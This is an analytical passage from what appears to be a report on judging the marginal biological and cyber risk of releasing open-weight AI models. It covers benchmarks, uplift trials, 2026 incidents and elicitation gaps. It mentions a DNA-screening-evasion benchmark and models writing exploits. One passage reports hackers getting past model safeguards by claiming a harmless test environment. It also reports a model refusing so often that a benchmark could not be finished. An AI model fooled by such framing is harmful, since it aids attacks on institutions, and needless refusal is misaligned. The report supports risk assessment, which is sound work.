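| VCT | Virology methods and troubleshooting | 107 | 52.0% | 3 (tied) | −4.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Practical work with pathogens of concern | 100 | 61.0% | 1 | +0.3 |
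| ABC-Bench, Fragment Design | Design DNA fragments with software tools | 10 | 82.1% | 11 | −17.9 |
| ABC-Bench, Screening Evasion | Simulated test against DNA-order screening | 10 | 27.9% | 11 | −18.3 |

Beam ranks first, third, eighth or eleventh depending on the test. Compared with Kimi K3, a strong competing model, Beam ranges from 1.6 points ahead on VCT to 18.3 points behind on Screening Evasion.

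Some of this movement comes from chance, refusals and scoring method rather than biology. On HPCT, the top five models are within one point of each other on 100 questions, so Beam's first place means very little. On WCB, Beam refused 4.9% of the time, and leaving out refusals lifts it from eighth to sixth. On Screening Evasion, Beam ranks eleventh by average score but fifth if each model is judged by its best of three attempts, because it sometimes found a good solution but often did not. With tests this small, random error may explain much of the variation between Beam and Kimi K3, and differences between tests are harder to separate from that error than they are in CAISI's data.

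The last column is more useful than the ranks because an attacker can download several open models and use each for what it does best. A new release therefore adds capability only where it beats every existing open model. Beam does so on one of the six tests, by 0.3 points. That supports Reflection's conclusion that Beam's contribution to biological-weapons capability is immaterial relative to other open models, at least for Beam as Reflection tested it.

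Sometimes the choice of test hardly matters. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), an open-weight coding model performed at or below the level of other open models on ProtocolQA, SeqQA (a test of DNA-sequence work), VCT and HPCT. Consistent results on four tests are much better evidence than a result on one, although on ProtocolQA and SeqQA Meta compared the model with open models of similar ability, which may not include the strongest.

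### Saturation

A test is saturated when most models score near the top. It can then no longer separate them, so a release appears to add nothing whether or not it does. On three of CAISI's nine tests, all in mathematics, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 both scored above 95% and about a point apart. Leaving those three out raises GLM-5.2's average deficit against GPT-5.5 from 11.6 to 16.9 points. In biology, 11 of Reflection's 13 models solved every Fragment Design task at least once in three attempts.

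Tests that are too hard can also hide differences between models. All the models in the gpt-oss study scored zero on the cyber ranges without hints, and neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 achieved arbitrary code execution. Models that all fail a test could still differ greatly in how close they came to succeeding.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the cyber range "The Last Ones", and AISI has since built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that those two models solved the hardest of them in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on "The Last Ones" in AISI's July study. The new range completely separates the two Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would probably not help a developer compare two weaker open models that both fail it.

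Even that result needs careful interpretation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and that no human defenders were watching the network.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers were in a model's training data. The security company Irregular looked for it in GLM-5.3 by planting vulnerabilities in open-source code and asking the model to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In some of these runs the memorised code gave an early clue, and in others it only supported something the model had already found, so the figure does not mean that 80% of the successes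 were false. Cutting off internet access does not prevent contamination, because the memorised code is stored in the model's weights.

A release looks more dangerous than it is if the new model has memorised more of the test than the comparison model, and safer if it has memorised less. Public tests have had more time to enter the training data of newer models, so contamination will more often exaggerate the new model's lead. But Irregular had noticed the same behaviour in closed models, and where contamination raises both models' scores equally, subtracting one score from the other removes the error.

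Evaluators can avoid contamination by writing tests and keeping them unpublished, as was done with TroubleshootingBench for the gpt-oss study. CAISI keeps a private test called PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored about 4 points below Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, and 18 points below it on PortBench. Contamination could explain the larger gap, but rewriting a whole program is also a different task from fixing a reported bug, so some of the change may be ordinary variation between tests.

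Open-weight models sometimes do better than closed ones on fresh tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes an experiment in which the company A Security built new web applications with planted vulnerabilities. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, more than any of the five closed models. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run but was the only model to find every vulnerability at least once in three runs, so which model did best depends on the measure. All the models worked inside A Security's own four-agent system, and the tasks were closer to AISI's narrow ones than to a long attack on a network.

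### Selective reporting

DeepSeek's own report on V4 Pro put the model about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI tested it in April 2026 on a suite of tests it had committed to in advance, including two held-out ones, and found it closest to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro was one point behind Opus 4.6 on GPQA, a science test, but 16 points behind on PortBench and about 14 behind on CTF-Archive, though CAISI estimated the CTF-Archive score from a subset of the tasks.

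Such a report can give a wrong overall picture even if every number in it is accurate. Suppose a developer runs six tests and the differences are normally distributed. The most favourable of the six will be about 1.3 standard deviations from the average. With a standard deviation of 13.5 points, as in the earlier example, publishing only that test shifts the result by about 17 points.

The direction of the bias depends on the report's purpose. A company promoting a model gains from tests on which the model scores close to the frontier, but in a risk assessment it gains from tests on which the model scores much like existing models.

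Test results can also be missing unintentionally, because a model refuses the tasks. SaferAI, a non-profit, compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on cyber and biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. The remaining comparison covers only the models and tasks that safeguards did not block.

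### Averages that hide disagreement

Averaging over tests makes the result depend less on which tests happen to be chosen, but it also hides disagreement between them. On CAISI's two cyber tests, Mythos Preview averages about 61% and GPT-5.5 about 56%, but Mythos Preview is far ahead on ExploitBench and slightly behind on CTF-Archive. This difference matters for estimating marginal risk because either model could serve as the comparison. GLM-5.2 trails Mythos Preview by 36 points on ExploitBench and 26 on CTF-Archive, while it trails GPT-5.5 by 19 and 31 points, respectively.

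CAISI combines its tests with a method it adapted from educational testing, item response theory. Each model gets a single ability and each task a single difficulty:

chance that a model solves a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Under this formula, a model that is better than another at one task is better at every task. This isn't true of real models, so the fitted ability is a compromise between results on different tests and depends on how those tests are weighted. CAISI gives equal weight to each field and to each test within a field, which is reasonable for a general ranking, but an attacker who needs one particular skill would weight the tests differently.

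Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes a similar index for cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses it to place GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. According to Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 matches Mythos 5 at detecting vulnerabilities but is far behind it at exploiting them. A model with the opposite strengths could rank the same on the index.

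## How far test scores stand in for real harm

A higher test score means more risk only if the capability it measures lets someone complete an attack that would otherwise have failed. The user has to get the right answer from the model and recognise that it is right. The answer has to help with a step that was holding the user back, and the user has to manage all the other steps without it. For a biological attack, those steps include obtaining materials, building and testing the agent, turning it into a weapon and releasing it. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, describes getting information from a model as one small step on that pathway. She says the risk is very hard to test from end to end, so evaluators rely on snapshots of parts of it.

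A test score can therefore overstate or understate the risk of real harm. A model that answers expert questions very well may not help a novice who cannot ask those questions or cannot tell why their cells keep dying. A model that gets only 30% of the questions right is a poor general adviser, but it may still help a trained biologist who is stuck on one problem, because the biologist needs only one answer and can usually tell good advice from bad.

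### The Active Site trial

The best evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial run by Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. Of these, 77 had access to large language models (LLMs) and the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The LLM group could use any of the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block hazardous requests, so in that respect they resembled open-weight models.

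The participants attempted five tasks that together imitate the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core series: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. Nobody gave the participants instructions or told them which materials to use, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

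Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the result is consistent with anything from LLMs cutting novices' success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

Other measures slightly favoured the LLM group. In cell culture, 68.8% of that group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the LLM group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. More of the LLM group than of the internet group reached each step except the last one in DNA assembly.

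Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model devised after the results were in. They estimated that LLMs raised success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. If the model is sound, there is about a 2.5% chance that LLMs raised success on such a task by a factor of more than 2.6. That is good evidence against the strongest claim of the time, that a chatbot could make a novice competent at virology within a couple of months.

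The trial by Hong and colleagues is weak evidence that LLMs gave no help. They planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the actual rates were far lower. They calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence.

The trial also provides little evidence about people with more training, more time or better models. It was easier than a real attempt in one respect, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", which Wallace and colleagues had set out to estimate for gpt-oss.

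Active Site's trial compared people who had LLMs with people who had none, but a developer about to publish weights needs to compare the new model with existing ones. That difference is probably smaller and so harder to detect. If 6% of novices would succeed with existing models and 8% with the new one, then by the standard formula a trial would need roughly 2,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, more than 30 times as many as Active Site had.

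### On the screen and at the bench

Studies of people working at a computer find much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere gave novices problems from eight biology test sets and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus.

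| Study | What participants did | LLM group compared with internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM Novice Uplift* | Answered questions and did computer-based tasks | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63–6.87) |
| UK AISI | Wrote a laboratory protocol | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol (2.8–7.9) |
| Hong and colleagues | A typical laboratory task, pooled estimate | 1.42 times the success rate (0.74–2.62) |
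| Hong and colleagues | Completed the core laboratory sequence | 0.79 times the success rate (0.24–2.62) |

The effect seems to shrink as the task gets closer to lab work, though some of the drop comes from comparing an odds ratio with a ratio of success rates. The odds ratio looks larger when success is common. If 30% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol (an invented figure), 4.7 times the odds would mean 67% in the LLM group, which is only 2.2 times the rate. The studies also used different people and tasks, and the Scale AI study was small, with 57 participants, ten of whom did all the written and multiple-choice work.

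That study also compares benchmark scores with what people achieve using the models. On the virology test VCT, novices helped by LLMs scored 28%, while recent LLMs working alone scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Some of that difference reflects newer models, but across the study LLMs alone often outperformed the novices using them. At least on this test, a developer who used a model's own score to estimate what a novice could do with it would overestimate how much the model helps.

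Why people get so little out of the models is less clear. Hong and colleagues found that heavier use of LLMs did not predict success at cell culture. UK AISI reports that novices in its own laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with the model, but it gives no figures. Persistent people may do more of everything, including using the model, so neither result establishes whether extra use helps. In the Active Site trial, both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single LLM, which makes sense for skills that are easier to show than to describe.

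### Bad advice in the Active Site trial

A later analysis of the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), makes it harder to defend many readers' conclusion that the trial proved hands-on skill was the barrier. If that conclusion were right, better models would change little. The analysis looked at the DNA assembly task, which begins with a step that needs no laboratory work, choosing which fragments to join and by what method.

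Going by what people used in their last attempt, Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people in the LLM group had both the right fragments and the right method. Twelve of them (41%) succeeded. The original coding instead counted the 56 people who had asked for the correct fragments, which gives a success rate of 21% and suggests that most failed at the hands-on work. But many of those 56 had also asked for wrong fragments.

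They attribute much of the failure to wrong advice from the models, and report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, also told the Hindustan Times that the earlier models often gave plausible but wrong answers.

Sixty people in the LLM group requested materials. If better advice had led all 60 to the right fragments and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, roughly 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, correcting one on-screen step could plausibly have raised completions considerably without any improvement in laboratory skill. Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models that would test this.

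### Linear and threshold relations

When one step of an attack blocks most people, harm may not rise smoothly with a model's test score. In an invented cybersecurity example, attackers make 200 attempts a year with a model's help, and each success does $10 million of damage. Everyone agrees that a model scoring 0% on some test gives attackers no chance of success, and that one scoring 100% gives them a 10% chance per attempt.

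If the relation is linear, the chance of success is one-tenth of the score. If there is a threshold, the chance stays at zero until the score reaches 62%, where the model can reliably do one essential step, and then jumps to 10%.

| Score of best available model, before and after release | Added harm per year, linear | Added harm per year, threshold at 62% |
|---|---|---|
| 55% to 60% | $10 million | $0 |
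| 60% to 65% | $10 million | $200 million |
| 65% to 70% | $10 million | $0 |

The same 5-point gain could add $10 million, nothing or $200 million in harm a year, and the developer could not find out which by running more tests with the same questions. If the developer knows only that a threshold exists somewhere between 0% and 100%, with every location equally likely, a 5-point gain has a 5% chance of crossing it. The expected added harm is then 5% of $200 million, or $10 million, the same as in the linear case. The risk is different, though, because 19 out of 20 such releases would add no harm and the other would add $200 million.

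Knowing more about where the threshold lies also changes the expected added harm. If experts can place it between 50% and 70%, a 5-point gain inside that range has a one-in-four chance of crossing it, and the expected added harm rises to $50 million. Studies like the transcript analysis are therefore valuable because they identify which step is blocking people and whether a model is close to clearing it.

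The real relation between test scores and harm probably lies between a steady rise and a sudden jump. Attackers lack different things, so the score at which a model helps them enough to cause harm varies, which makes the overall rise more gradual. For a narrow group, such as trained biologists who all lack the same skill, the rise would be closer to a jump.

### Epoch AI's assessment and the case for precaution

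In June 2025, before the Active Site trial began, Epoch AI published *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of how eight AI developers tested for biological risk. Ho and Berg (2025) concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that LLMs could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Models had nearly saturated most of the public benchmarks, and developers published so little about their other tests that outsiders largely had to trust the results. The tests also did not cover two obstacles that sceptics stress, physical skill and access to a laboratory.

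Some of Ho and Berg's criticisms apply directly to tests in the gpt-oss study. ProtocolQA uses published protocols with mistakes added, and a real attacker could look up the correct versions. They considered VCT much more informative because its questions cover practical virology problems whose answers are hard to find online.

They also argue that a low score on such tests is a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, whereas a high score is ambiguous. The inference from a low score is reasonable for novices, who need help with nearly everything, but less reliable for skilled users, who may need help with only one narrow problem.

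When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it switched on stricter protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would give meaningful help towards such weapons. Ho and Berg still called this "largely justified", since the tests made the danger plausible without establishing it. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) notes that developers and government institutes now treat an AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern.

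The sceptical and precautionary readings of the test scores mostly agree on the evidence but differ over who bears the burden of proof. The tests will not satisfy anyone who wants proof of danger before accepting restrictions, or anyone who wants proof of safety before a release. The case for requiring proof of safety is stronger for open weights than it was for Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic could relax its protections later, whereas nobody can recall published weights. But holding back a model achieves little if an equally capable open one is already available.

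Newer tests try to get closer to ordinary laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, then compared the agents' next step with what the laboratory had decided. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. An experienced user might supply such a hint but a novice could not, so the 41% score would understate the help to experienced users and possibly overstate the help to novices. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a similar set of 100 tasks, on the grounds that benchmarks built from published figures may miss the ambiguity of everyday data.

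### What cyber tests leave out

Cyber tests are closer to the real activity than biology tests are, because simulated and real attacks both consist of commands typed into computers. They differ mostly in the target. The author of a CTF task puts a flaw in it, so a solution is guaranteed to exist, and there is a clear sign when the model has found it. The system has no other users, and the model has no need to avoid detection. It also doesn't have to choose a victim or turn access into money.

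UK AISI's cyber ranges contain vulnerabilities, so there is always a way in. Ranges also tend to be less hardened than a well-run company's systems. They usually have no defenders who respond to an intrusion, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. If each of 32 steps carried a 3% chance of an alert that led a defender to cut the attacker off, only 38% of the attacks that would have succeeded on an undefended range would reach the end.

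Epoch AI's work on web browsers gives an idea of how much the target matters. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 did this on its own against six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing. The result was a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. A similar attempt on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed, according to the Russian report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026).

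GLM-5.3 had scored well on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. A working exploit for one component evidently falls well short of a working attack on the whole browser, though the failure to produce one does not show that Chrome is safe. Kumari reports that Anthropic's testers got the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash to chain a recently disclosed Chrome flaw with another known one, using 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of model time.

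Tests also leave out things that would help an attacker, which can make scores too low. In most tests the model works alone on a target it did not pick, while a criminal can help the model when it gets stuck, or abandon a difficult network and try an easier one. A low success rate can be enough for an attacker who has many targets. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 fully succeeded in only 4% of 100 tasks on Anthropic's internal test of taking control of programs. Yet researchers working with the model found exploitable flaws in wireless drivers, graphics drivers and the software of network devices, all in isolated tests. A test range without defenders may also be realistic for small organisations with poor security.

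### Scores and the incidents of 2026

Cyber harm is easier to study than biological harm in one respect, because cyberattacks happen all the time. If test scores track harm, the spread of capable open-weight models should eventually show up in real incidents. GLM-5.3 is a natural case to watch. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in mid-August Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks because of its hacking ability. A series of serious vulnerabilities came to light in October, less than two months after the weights became public.

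Closed models found the best-known of these flaws. Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, could let a remote attacker take over a server. Sundararajan's *Black October* attributes their discovery to the firm Calif, which used OpenAI models, and to Google's Wiz, which used in-house ones. Closed models also found the serious Linux flaws described in Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Anthropic's Claude wrote a working attack for a remotely exploitable flaw. OpenAI's automated system produced 948 working exploits that turn limited access to a Linux machine into full control, at about $1,279 each. Hackaday had seen no mass exploitation of the remote flaw by early November.

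Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) cites Epoch AI data in which reports of serious vulnerabilities from major software providers and projects rose from a couple of dozen a month a few years ago to about 600. That count reflects search effort as much as danger, and many discoveries lead to repairs, so it is not a direct measure of harm.

Attackers used the PHP flaws. Cloudflare's chief executive claimed that attempts rose from thousands to millions after details leaked, according to Sundararajan. Confirmed break-ins were much rarer. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* describes a campaign in which attackers took over 24 firewalls in four countries, and explains that each new target needs its own version of the exploit. The number of attempts rose sharply while the chance of success per attempt stayed low, and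 a capability score would not have predicted either of these terms in the expected-harm formula.

The part that open-weight models played in those attacks is unknown. Investigators found signs of AI-assisted tools in the firewall campaign but no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. In a test by the security company Hacktron, frontier models could adapt the exploit to a new target within hours, while the open models it tried could not adapt it at all. This suggests that open models contributed little to that step, but it is one vendor's result on one flaw.

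The clearest report that an open-weight model may have contributed to real harm concerns attacks on 400 financial institutions in Latin America. Mother Jones, citing The Information, says that hackers largely automated the attacks with models from Anthropic, Moonshot and SpaceXSI, Elon Musk's AI company. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models but also hosts them, and it is unclear whether the hackers used the hosted version or ran their own copy. They got around some safeguards by persuading the models that they were working in a harmless test environment. The hackers would not have needed to do this with a copy whose refusals they had already removed, so at least some of the models probably still had their safeguards.

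Open models can raise an attacker's chance of success, but they have also helped defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the company during a test.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has argued that the alarm was excessive. GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back in April, yet more than a month after the weights came out he saw little public evidence of new harm. After the October disclosures, Lambert (2026) revisited the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He still largely believed that open weights had accelerated existing trouble without causing a step change, but he was nervous about it and thought "fine" might have been the wrong word. He points out that finding an exploit is only one stage of an attack, since someone with Epoch's Firefox exploit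 would still have to get people to visit the page.

His argument is a useful check on predictions of immediate disaster, which look wrong so far, but it is weaker evidence that the marginal risk was small. Two months is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool and for investigators to trace what they did with it. Known incidents will also tend to understate the part played by open weights, because a company that hosts a closed model can find misuse in its logs and report it, whereas an attacker who runs a downloaded model on private hardware leaves no such log. The absence of such incidents from the news is therefore weaker evidence of low risk than a developer might think.

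## Unequal fine-tuning, tools and compute across the models compared

Even a test that tracks harm well will give the wrong marginal risk if the evaluator draws out one model's abilities more fully than the other's. Wallace and colleagues listed this source of noise as "scaffolding differences", but they described a difference in fine-tuning. Differences in tools, computing budgets and hosting cause the same problem.

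### The bias formula

Each measured score is the best score an attacker could obtain from the model minus the elicitation gap. Subtracting the comparison model's measured score from the new model's gives:

measured difference = true difference − (gap of the new model − gap of the comparison model)

The true difference between two models is the difference between the best scores attackers could get from them. Suppose the new model scores 60 in the evaluation but attackers could get 62 from it, while the comparison model scores 55 but attackers could get 61. The measured difference is 5 points and the true difference is 1. If the gaps of 2 and 6 points were swapped, attackers could get 66 and 57, and the true difference would be 9. An evaluator who knows only the measured scores can't tell these cases apart.

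If testing understates two models' capabilities by the same amount, however large, the errors cancel when the models are compared. Putting equal effort into testing each model does not guarantee this, because a better prompt or a longer run may help one model much more than the other.

The size of a gap also depends on the attacker. A hobbyist and a well-funded group would get different best scores from the same weights, and both would probably do better in a year as methods improve. A gap can be negative if the evaluator has something that attackers lack. The usual example is a closed model that its developer gives the evaluator with the safeguards switched off.

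### Six differences in set-up

The table gives the most likely direction of each bias when a developer tests its own new model against other people's.

| Difference | Common case | New model's measured lead |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Only the new model gets extra training | Too large |
| Browser and command line | Only the new model has the tools, or has practised with them | Too large, if the tools help on that test |
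| Scaffold | The developer adjusted it to suit the new model | Too large |
| Token limit | Both models have the same limit, but the new one works at greater length | Too small |
| Number of attempts | The new model gets more tries per task | Too large |
| Hosting | The comparison model runs on an outside company's servers with poorer settings | Too large |

All of these differences can also work in the opposite direction. An outside evaluator who runs an unfamiliar open model without special preparation will tend to underestimate its capabilities.

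In the gpt-oss study, gpt-oss had the advantage in both fine-tuning and tools, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this led them to underestimate the other open models' worst-case capabilities. They also compared those models with the released version of gpt-oss without browsing, the closest match to their set-up. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model scored at or near the level of that version. In cybersecurity, a browser barely helped gpt-oss, so giving one to only one model would have mattered much less than in biology.

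The number of attempts can have a large effect. Evaluators often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt at some task has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − 0.9^k

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl et al., 2025) lists the number of attempts allowed in earlier evaluations: 3 in the original Cybench study, 12 in OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini, and 30 in Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt would score 27%, 72% or 96% under these limits. A developer who copies a comparison score from another report without checking how many attempts it allowed could therefore greatly overstate or understate the difference between the models.

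Giving both models the same number of attempts removes that error, but the gap between them still depends on the number chosen. If another model succeeds at the same task 20% of the time, it leads by 10 percentage points with one attempt, 21 with 12 and 4 with 30.

The right number of attempts to allow a model depends on the attack. Someone looking for flaws in a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like, whereas a live website may lock an account after a few failed logins. Wei and colleagues recommend assessing these situations separately. Wallace and colleagues thought a well-resourced group searching open-source code might be able to make the hundreds of attempts gpt-oss would need on hard CTF challenges, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

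Token limits are hard to compare because they can count reread tokens differently. An agent usually rereads the record of its work before each new step. If a run has 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the record, the model reads about 2.5 million tokens in total, although only 100,000 of them are new. CAISI allows for this by counting output in full and new input at 23%, then adding 2% of all input, including what the model rereads. A limit of one million weighted tokens therefore allows far more work than a limit of one million that counts every rereading in full.

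The same number of tokens can also cost very different amounts depending on the model. At the prices AISI used in July 2026, a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could therefore run the DeepSeek model 71 times. If each run had a 3% chance of completing the attack (an invented figure), the chance of at least one success would be 88%. AISI gave every model ten runs, which is a fair way to compare skill but doesn't measure what each model could achieve on a fixed budget.

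Differences in hosting are easy to overlook because every host supposedly runs the same weights, but a host may compress them to save memory, limit how much text the model can handle, or change other settings. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, using the compressed version that Z.ai appears to serve. To check for errors, it reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests before relying on its results on others. A developer could do the same for each comparison model at little cost.

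The same weights can score differently on the same test. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report, with a standard error of 0.9 points, and 24% in the joint assessment that UK AISI and CAISI published 15 days later. Random error or a small change in set-up could explain the difference. Comparing Kimi K3's 32% from the later document with GLM-5.2's score from the earlier one would give Kimi K3 a lead of about 11 points instead of 8.

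### Measured effects of scaffold and budget

Wei and colleagues measured how much an attacker with very little money could improve a model's performance. With a published scaffold and one attempt per challenge, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, solved 58% of 36 test challenges from a competition for high school students. They then allowed 8 hours of extra computing on an H100 chip, which cost less than $36, but no outside expertise or help from a stronger model. The best use of that budget raised the score to above 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%.

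Some of that gain is arithmetic, because the higher score counts a success in any of several attempts and the starting score counts only one. Only an attacker who can retry gets this benefit, and Wei and colleagues found larger gains for such attackers than for those with a single chance. They also found that another low-cost change did better than repeating the attempt, so even a high pass@k is not a worst case.

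Other measured effects range from nothing to more than 30 points.

| Change | Model and test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours of extra computing on one chip (Wei and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, high school CTF tasks | From 58% to above 81% |
| Additional elicitation methods (Wallace and colleagues) | gpt-oss, CTF tasks | At most 4 points higher |
| Leaving out a prompt that Z.ai supplied (CAISI) | Mathematics tests | 5–10% lower |
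| 20 times as many tokens per task (AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, narrow cyber tasks | Same closest closed models |
| Two months of further work by Z.ai | GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, ExploitBench | From 21–24% to 54% |

The first two rows probably differ because one setup had more room for improvement than the other. Wei and colleagues started with an older model, a simple scaffold and fairly easy tasks, while OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively. An evaluator therefore can't use a gap measured on one model as a standard correction for another.

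The last row shows how much fine-tuning can add when a developer has the skill and money. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the improvement over GLM-5.2 entirely to fine-tuning, and Axios reports that Z.ai trained the new model specifically for cybersecurity. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June 2026, so anyone with equal resources could in principle have made similar gains. Few attackers have Z.ai's resources, and the 54% is Z.ai's own figure from its own set-up, which exaggerates or understates the improvement by an unknown amount. Still, when Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3, it also found complete exploits where the government institutes had found none with GLM-5.2. A pre-release study of GLM-5.2 that added 4 points for stronger elicitation, as the gpt-oss result might suggest, would have missed most of the improvement.

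A better scaffold can raise an older model's score to a newer model's level without any change to its weights. Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) reports that a system of several cooperating agents running GLM-5.2 solved 84.8% of the 1,507 tasks on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities. Z.ai reports 84.5% for GLM-5.3. If a developer tested GLM-5.3 in a strong scaffold and GLM-5.2 in a plain one, attackers could already get some of GLM-5.3's measured lead by improving GLM-5.2's scaffold.

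Tencent's result does not isolate the scaffold's effect, because it includes no run of GLM-5.2 in a plain scaffold. When Tencent replaced GLM-5.1 with GLM-5.2 inside the same system, the score rose by 0.8 points. The best closed models also score about 84% on this test, so all these systems may be close to the highest score the tasks allow, in which case a better model or scaffold would raise the score little.

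AISI repeated its narrow tests with the larger token limit, and the results suggest that the smaller limit had not caused the gaps of four and five months. AISI also enlarged the set of tasks for the repeat, which makes the effect of the token limit slightly harder to isolate.

More tokens don't help much if the scaffold or prompt doesn't suit the model. AISI says that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" the best performance of open-weight models. If so, the open models have the larger gaps in the formula, their measured deficit is bigger than the true one, and the 4 to 7 months that AISI reports is somewhat too long. The size of the error is unclear, because "slightly" is AISI's judgement and the token check tested only one of the possible causes.

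### When a measured lead is an upper bound

Wallace and colleagues argued that, because most differences in set-up favoured gpt-oss, any model that still scored higher must be more capable. This argument applies only to models that outscored gpt-oss.

The bias formula shows why this can work. If the extra effort leaves the new model with a gap no larger than the comparison model's, the term in brackets is zero or negative, and:

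true difference ≤ measured difference

The measured lead is then an upper bound on the true lead, apart from random error. In the earlier example, the measured lead was 5 points and the true lead was 1, so a developer who reported "at most 5" would have been right without knowing either gap.

An upper bound is most useful when it is close to zero. On the Tacit Knowledge test, the fine-tuned gpt-oss only matched Kimi K2, which had not been fine-tuned in this way, so gpt-oss probably added nothing on that test. When the measured lead is large, as it was on TroubleshootingBench, the bound does very little to narrow down how much the model added.

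A developer who relies on the one-sided argument should also show, for each test, that the extra effort raised the score. Fine-tuning hardly changed gpt-oss's cyber scores, so the new model's gap there may have been about as large after training as before. Training can even widen a gap. When Wei and colleagues trained their model on 33 of its own successful solutions, longer training improved its single-attempt score on the practice tasks, but its attempts became more alike and it did worse when it had many tries.

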